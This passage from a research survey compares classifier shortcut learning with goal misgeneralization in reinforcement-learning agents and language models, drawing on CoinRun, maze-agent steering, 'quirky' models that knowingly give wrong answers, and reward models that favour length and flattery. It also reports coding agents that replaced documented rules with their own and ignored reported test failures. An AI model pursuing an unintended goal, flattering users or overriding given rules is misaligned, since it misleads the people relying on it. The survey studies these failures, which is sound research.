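| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Tuning the damaged block always worked. When the last layer was damaged, tuning the third block worked just as well, because that block could learn to produce features that suited the damaged weights. But when the third block was damaged, tuning the last layer reached only 62.0%.

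When retraining an earlier block repairs a network, the block may only be compensating for a bad last layer. If retraining the earlier block works but retraining the last layer alone does not, the representation was probably inadequate, provided that both attempts had enough data.

Researchers use causal tracing to look for the layers that store a fact in a language model. They corrupt the model's input, then restore the original activations at one layer and check whether the right answer returns. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly found that the results did not indicate which layer to edit to change the fact.

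Retraining a particular set of layers can also help without that set being the best choice. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) divided an image classifier into seven groups of layers and retrained three that a diagnostic had selected, which corrected more errors than it caused. It then tested all 35 possible sets of three. The group with the largest gradients on misclassified images was a good target but not the best one, while retraining the groups with the smallest gradients did harm. Lee and colleagues had also used gradients, setting each layer's learning rate by the size of its gradient relative to its weights. This worked well in the noise experiment, but on Waterbirds and CelebA it did no better than tuning every layer equally.

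The link between the type of shift and the layers that need to change also appears in much larger systems. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five robot-control models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained one region of each model at a time and measured how far its weights moved. In all five models, changes in appearance moved the vision encoder most, reworded instructions moved the language network most, and new objects moved both the vision encoder and the part that produces actions. Syed and colleagues caution that a large region may move a lot because it is compensating for errors elsewhere.

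On a real robot arm with reworded instructions, the researchers' method chose a small update, mostly to the late language layers, that raised successes from 5 to 21 out of 30. Retraining all 7.5 billion weights gave 22. Concentrating on one region worked less well when appearance, layout, objects and instructions all changed at once. In simulation, with about the same number of trainable weights, one of the models succeeded 56.1% of the time when only the most affected region could change, 62.4% when the researchers spread the trainable weights evenly across regions, and 73.4% when they divided them according to each region's estimated need.

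## Failures of feature use compared with goal misgeneralization

When a new last layer repairs a classifier, the original failure looks more like ability directed at the wrong target than a lack of ability. Researchers make a similar distinction for agents, which choose actions instead of labels. They usually train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward.

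### Two ways to fail in a new situation

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines the two failures informally. In capability misgeneralization, a system acts incompetently outside its training distribution. In goal misgeneralization, it acts competently there but advances an unintended high-level goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent. (This is not the Shah from the earlier experiments on simplicity bias.) The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training a partner often showed it the right one. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles, but it followed the partner and kept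 incurring penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a formal test. Write τ for the path an agent takes, p_agt(τ) for the path's probability averaged over agents with many possible goals, and p_dev(τ) for its probability averaged over "devices", which follow fixed rules without pursuing anything. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

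p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

On scripted paths through a grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led straight to the goal's old position. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching what the agent does.

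Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally define a system as capable if tuning it for the task is quick compared with learning the task from scratch.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

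Running to the end wall would look the same as running right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. In 950 test images, its estimates hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. The critic shares its early layers with the actor, which chooses the actions, so the two received the same features but learned different substitutes for the coin.

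Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it evidently collected coins only by happening to run into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour. Both experiments measured behaviour, so they don't settle whether the network represents the coin.

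Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels largely prevented the failure. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested similar maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). With ordinary training, agents in one game learned the intended goal when about 1% of the levels distinguished it from the substitute goal, but agents in two other games needed about 10%.

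### Who compares the two failures

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can resemble a classifier's use of unreliable features, but that capability and goal failures are hard to separate in classifiers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say goal misgeneralization is similar to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is a reward function. Shah and colleagues go further and count several classifiers as examples of it. One was meant to detect skin tumours but responded to rulers in the photographs, so they list detecting rulers as its misgeneralized goal.

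These comparisons don't distinguish classifiers that represent the core feature from classifiers that lack it. Shah and colleagues come closest with an imaginary assistant that books flights for a user named Alice. It scores each flight by

θ₁ · cost + θ₂ · stops + θ₃ · night

where the last term is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's own preferences correspond to the weights (−1, −5, −3), since she dislikes expensive flights, stops and flying at night. But her past choices also fit the weights (1, −5, 2), with which the assistant books expensive night flights. New weights would correct this, so the assistant counts as capable of the task. It isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because that would require a feature it doesn't have.

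The assistant works like a frozen extractor with a last layer on top. These papers don't extend the example to trained classifiers, but that inference follows naturally from their definition of capability. A network that represents the core feature but underweights it can be tuned quickly, and its failure resembles goal misgeneralization, while a network that lacks the feature can't be tuned quickly, and its failure resembles missing capability. By this standard, the Waterbirds networks can recognise birds, even if pretraining supplied most of that ability. The Dominoes network trained on cars and trucks at 100% correlation has not been shown to be capable of recognising vehicles, since a probe on it did no better than the control.

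### Evidence for the comparison

Last-layer retraining keeps the classifier's existing features. The CoinRun agent also had skills a repair could keep, since it could already run, jump and avoid enemies. However, Langosco and colleagues trained new agents on the more varied levels, so those agents learned their skills and their goal together. Briefly tuning the original agent on levels with moved coins would be closer to last-layer retraining.

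Better general ability also may not fix either failure. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plans using a learned transition model, which predicts what each action will do, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted outcomes. Suppose the reward model in a game like CoinRun mistakenly rewards reaching the wall. With a poor transition model, the agent often falls into pits on the way. A better transition model reduces these failures of capability, but it also gets the agent past the coin and to the wall more reliably. They conclude that methods that usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when the goal is wrong.

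The evidence from classifiers is less worrying, since stronger language networks did better on the worst group of MultiNLI even without a new last layer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a way that greater ability could help agents too. They train an agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score, much as group DRO focuses on the worst group. A more capable system should be better at finding these levels.

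Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence that an agent's goals can behave like weights on features. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, sometimes followed by a second object, then offered them pairs of objects and recorded which one they reached first. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Training had not required the agents to have such consistent preferences.

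Brown and Young then modelled an object's value as a weighted sum of its features, in which more salient features gain value faster. If an agent starts with no preferences and the features don't affect one another, training on one object divides its value among its features in proportion to their squared salience. If shape has a salience of 2 and colour has a salience of 1, shape gets 80% of the value, so an object with only the right shape is worth four times as much as one with only the right colour. The max-margin classifier favours features with larger scales in the same way.

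When a feature of the second goal was already valuable to the agents from the first stage of training, the goal's other feature gained much less value, much as one feature can limit learning about another in classifiers. The weighted sum describes the agents' choices, but it doesn't show that their networks contain such weights. It also suits this task unusually well, because every object combines one colour and one shape.

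*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) examines language models trained on people's preferences between answers. It links reliance on spurious correlations to flattery and overlong answers in today's models, and to potentially severe goal misgeneralization in future ones. The paper analyses log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of features.

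### Where the comparison breaks down

A classifier has no plans, and its output for one picture doesn't affect which picture it gets next. Saying that it has the goal of detecting rulers only describes its outputs. Shah and colleagues' definition allows this, since it doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally. But these researchers worry about agents that can use their abilities over many steps to reach very bad outcomes, and a shortcut in an image classifier is no evidence that a network can do that.

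Capabilities and goals are also easier to separate in theory in agents than in classifiers. Langosco and colleagues roughly equate capability with understanding how the environment works, and goals with understanding what earns reward. A classifier only maps pictures to labels, so its "capability" has to mean something like having the right features, which is a narrower idea.

Even in agents, capability failures and goal misgeneralization can overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Making this estimate takes capability, because the agent has to understand how it would reach the target. An agent that estimates poorly may therefore pursue a bad target.

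The two failures may also need different repairs. A classifier's shortcut can lie in a single linear map, which makes it clear which layer to refit. An agent's goal may depend on many layers and on its past actions. The CoinRun actor and critic also disagreed, so correcting the reward estimates alone might not change what the agent does.

A failure of feature use can also make an agent incompetent. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent for the video game Pong, in which the opponent's paddle almost always moves level with the ball. The agent uses the paddle to locate the ball, so when the researchers hide the opponent, the agent moves the wrong way and misses the ball. In CoinRun, the agent uses its shortcut to decide where to go, and its other skills remain intact when the shortcut fails.

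People sometimes disagree about whether a failure is one of goals or of capability. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown values that it had to request. When then given 6 + 2 to evaluate, Gopher first requested the value of 6. They interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of asking at least one question. In the online discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization*, one reader objects that this and other examples are failures of capability, and attributes Gopher's mistake to faulty pattern-matching. The objection is reasonable here, since a model can repeat the form of its examples without pursuing a goal.

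### Four combinations

Whether a failing system behaves competently is a separate question from whether it represents the intended feature. For example, an agent can run to the end of a level without representing coins at all. The table gives an example of each combination, though only the Pong agent is a trained system.

| Intended feature | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | Competent, wrong goal | A scheduling assistant knows that Alice prefers video calls during a pandemic but keeps booking restaurants |
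| Not represented | Competent, wrong goal | A flight assistant should minimize daytime flights but has no such feature, and reliably books the cheapest trip |
| Represented | Incompetent | A Pong agent steers by the opponent's paddle and misses the ball, if its network also represents the ball |
| Not represented | Incompetent | A policy has memorized one route through a maze and moves at random when it starts elsewhere |

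Shah and colleagues' hypothetical scheduling assistant is the closest counterpart to a classifier that underweights its core feature. The flight assistant in the second row resembles the Dominoes network that used only the digits. Both reliably follow the wrong feature, although they lack the one they would need for the intended task. So a system can look competent even when it lacks the core feature, and competent behaviour is not evidence that a small repair would work.

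Measuring how consistent a system's errors are doesn't solve this problem. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran language models at least 30 times on most questions and divided their errors into bias, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, such as choosing a different one each time. The share due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They associate bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but a classifier that hasn't learned the core feature can also make the same mistake every time, so consistent errors fit both of the first two rows.

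Recent coding agents show a similar mixture of failures. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 failed attempts by twelve models and assigned each a main cause. In 72 attempts, the agent failed because it mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 25 of these, it replaced a documented rule with one of its own and kept defending it, and in 21 it never corrected a violation reported by a test it had run. Another 24 attempts ended in collapse, such as malformed commands or identical resubmissions. In the 72 cases, the agents often had the information they needed, but the paper doesn't establish whether their networks represented what that information meant for the task.

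## Whether agents and language models that go wrong represent the intended goal

If the CoinRun agent's network already represents the coin, a small fix might redirect the agent to it. Otherwise, the agent first has to learn to recognise coins. Researchers can't tell which is true from behaviour alone, so they have looked inside a few game-playing agents for the intended goal that the agents don't pursue, and inside language models for right answers that the models don't give.

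### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on ordinary levels and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then put the first agent on the random levels, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

At first they had the agent ask whenever its choice of action was uncertain. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

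To see how much better the decisions about when to ask for help could get, they trained two helper policies on the random levels by reinforcement learning. At each step, a helper gives control to either the agent or the expert. One helper receives the raw image, and the other receives the agent's internal features.

| Helper's input | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
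|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that receives the raw image responds to the coin. The helper that receives the agent's features tends to ask for help near ledges, where the agent has to judge a jump. Many coins in these levels are on ledges, so getting help there is a good strategy even for a policy that can't detect coins. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

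This evidence is indirect because the helper was rewarded when the coin was reached, not for detecting it. A policy can ignore information in its input, just as a last layer can. The ledge strategy also left little to gain from looking for the coin, since both helpers did far better than every other method and beat the expert.

The second helper's rates are also a little puzzling. If it asks near ledges and coins are often on ledges, it should ask more often when a coin is present, but it asks less than half as often. Something else about those scenes may explain this, or the features may contain some information about the coin after all.

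A linear probe for the coin would be more direct, but Trinh and colleagues don't report one. Such a probe would need an untrained network as a control. In one maze task, *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a probe could read the distance to the goal almost perfectly even from a random projection of the goal's position. A failed probe can also mislead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found little sign of one planning concept in a game-playing agent, but probes could decode a modified version of it.

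The choice of layer matters as well. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes an agent that collects keys and then a gem. Linear probes identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy in the third convolutional layer but only at chance level in the last layer, apparently because the network had by then turned the target into a movement. Trinh and colleagues seem to have taken their agent's features from the penultimate layer, so an earlier layer might still represent the coin.

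### A coin detector

In earlier work, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did find a coin detector. They trained a small convolutional network on CoinRun for about two billion steps and grouped the activations of its third layer into a few patterns. One pattern picked out coins, and others buzzsaws and enemies. The network once falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown background shape, and its estimate of future success rose from 95% to 98% for one step. The detector therefore influenced the value estimate, yet the same network runs past coins in the middle of a level.

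The network may have learned to detect a coin in its usual surroundings rather than coins in general. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, and the shape that fooled the network happened to be next to a wall. The network also trained for ten times as many steps as the agent that Langosco and colleagues studied, whose value estimates hardly depended on the coin.

Hilton and colleagues suspect that a network forms interpretable features only for things that vary enough in training. When they trained a network on just 100 levels, they could interpret far fewer of its features. If they are right, a network is less likely to represent the coin separately from its surroundings when the coin always appears at the end of the level. Shah and colleagues found that an agent needed only a little variety. After training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, it collected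 coins placed anywhere.

The agent may also be able to learn about moved coins without reward information. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning on the test levels without this information collected the coin in 65.4% of them, compared with 59.1% for an agent with the usual training and 55.5% for a baseline agent. But the extra training could have created new features, so the gain doesn't prove that the original features were good enough.

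Hilton and colleagues also edited the network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws. The edit raised the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws from 0.4% to 12.8%, and had no measurable effect on its other abilities. When they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, that share was 32.2%, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, and the detector they disabled was only part of its representation of them.

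### A maze agent that tracks the cheese

The clearest case of an agent that represents a goal it often fails to pursue is a maze-solving agent. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach cheese in or near the top-right corner of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one that had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5×5 region at that corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, it reaches the cheese about 71% of the time.

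The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels track the cheese. They tested the 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The network therefore uses the cheese's location as well as representing it.

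Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the agent toward the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network probably has other circuits that track the cheese.

These results don't carry over to the coin, because the cheese moved around during training, if only within a corner, so tracking it was useful. Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region where it could appear was quite large. Some variety in the goal's position may be enough for a network to represent the goal, but the agent needs much more before it reliably pursues it.

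The channels may also represent the cheese only as an object, not as a goal. In the online post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the same team describes a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent ignore the cheese most of the time, and often act exactly as if there were none. A vector from one maze worked in another if the cheese was in about the same place. This suggests that the subtraction mainly hides the cheese from the later layers and leaves any preference for cheese unchanged.

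A repair would have to do the opposite and make the agent pursue cheese that it now ignores. Mini and colleagues found that adding the cheese vector did not do this. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it, which might have corrected the agent, did not make it less likely to go there. The vector edits that worked therefore all drew the agent away from the cheese. Setting an activation by hand at the cheese's location might work better, but this requires knowing where the cheese is.

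The key-collecting agent was also easier to steer toward a different key than toward the gem. During training it had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to unlock the way to the gem. In a test maze without locks it could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it go for the green key in 94% of trials. The same kind of edit sent it to the gem in at most 50% of trials when applied to the first layer, at most 12% when applied to the second and at most 3% when applied to the fourth.

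### Right answers that language models do not give

Language models offer a cleaner test because researchers can train them to give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on twelve sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". One of these mistakes was relying on negation words, the MultiNLI shortcut.

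A linear probe trained with correct labels on the final layer distinguished true from false almost equally well in both contexts, with an AUROC of 0.867 for Alice and 0.862 for Bob (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models therefore still encoded the right answers in a usable form even where they gave wrong ones.

A harder test is whether a probe can find those answers without any labels from the untrustworthy context. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes only to easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. They measured

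(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor comes from a probe that predicts Bob's wrong answers and the ceiling from one that predicts Alice's right answers. On average the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, which recovers about three quarters of the gap. For the negation shortcut it recovered 86%.

The results depended on the layer here too, with probes on middle layers usually matching the truth and some on later layers matching the answer the model was going to give. Recovery was also slightly lower when the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights (69%) than when they made a small, restricted change to them (76%).

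The quirky models resemble a failure of feature use, but their training made this outcome likely because they still had to compute the right answers to respond correctly to Alice. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, never had to tell the coin from the end of the level during training. The quirky models are also unusually easy to redirect, since changing one name in the prompt is enough.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, studied a model that gives hints about a secret word but never states it. They uncovered the word both by examining the model's internals and by using only its outputs. This shows that a model can hold information it doesn't state, but this model still uses the information, because it needs the word to produce the hints.

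*MechELK* (2026) combines probes with interventions to separate knowledge the model has from mere correlates. It reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. This is encouraging, but the percentage must depend heavily on which questions and models the researchers chose.

### Reward models that favour length and flattery

Shortcuts can also enter the training signal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's preferences to score answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) cites earlier findings that these scores correlate strongly with text length, and that answers tend to get longer when a model trains to raise its score. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) name an overly agreeable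 tone as another spurious feature.

Several new training methods reduce the problem:

- Lu and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct the intent of a prompt from an answer, and use its errors to guide the reward model. The decoder picks the shorter and less flattering answer 87.7% of the time, although a shorter answer isn't always a better one.
- *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers that differ in one real aspect of quality, along with pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and count as ties. This raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4%.
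- *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model whose average score for mathematical answers hardly changes with their length.

These gains don't show what was wrong with the original reward models. The models may have represented the quality of an answer well but given length too much weight, or they may have represented quality poorly. A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that produces the score. Retraining only that layer on pairs of answers matched for length and tone could help distinguish the two explanations.

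### Goals inside language models that act

An agent's goal has to guide many steps, unlike the intended answer to a question, which is a single fact. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals in a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had to write code for several subtasks in order. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, whose outputs encode the next subtask. They used these outputs to describe the subtask three tokens before its code began, and the description at least partly matched what the model then did more than 90% of the time.

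Copying the outputs into a run in a different programming language made the model carry out the copied subtask there in up to 96% of cases. A small intervention can therefore redirect a language model, but removing a goal was harder. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the same 122 heads from reading the task, the model could still do most of its work. Its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250.

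The coding model was doing what the prompt asked, so the intended goal and the goal it was acting on were the same. In a model that has gone wrong, this method would presumably reveal the goal the model is acting on. Finding an intended goal that the model represents but doesn't follow is a different task.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether goals can be read from a network's internals at all. It reports that classifiers given the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, could not identify which task a network had learned. The paper's explanation is that too many different networks can realize the same goal. This is a reason for caution about reading goals from raw weights, but the other studies here examined activations. The result may not apply to them, because networks with very different weights can compute nearly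 the same thing.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closest to testing whether a failing language-model agent still represents its goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, move through a grid to a goal square, with the whole map in its prompt. A nonlinear probe reconstructed a rough map from the model's activations and on average placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was 39% accurate, compared with about 76% for the nonlinear probe, so refitting a linear layer might not be enough to use this information.

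Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map would have been right on the reconstructed one. They take this as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the agreement must be chance, because there are only four possible moves and more than one can be right. The model's moves also fitted the true map better overall than the reconstructed one. In preliminary tests, changing the activations in a single layer had no effect on the moves, so the researchers had to change all the layers at once.

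Broad pretraining probably makes it more likely that a network represents the intended goal. A language model has already been trained on text about goals and mazes before it is given the task, while the CoinRun agent learns only from its reward. In the experiments with quirky models, probes recovered more of the right answers from more capable base models. However, these studies don't compare pretrained and untrained versions of the same agent. Training both on CoinRun and probing each for the coin would be a much better test.

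Pretraining may also give a model competing goals. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had the key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's instructions did not always override this association.
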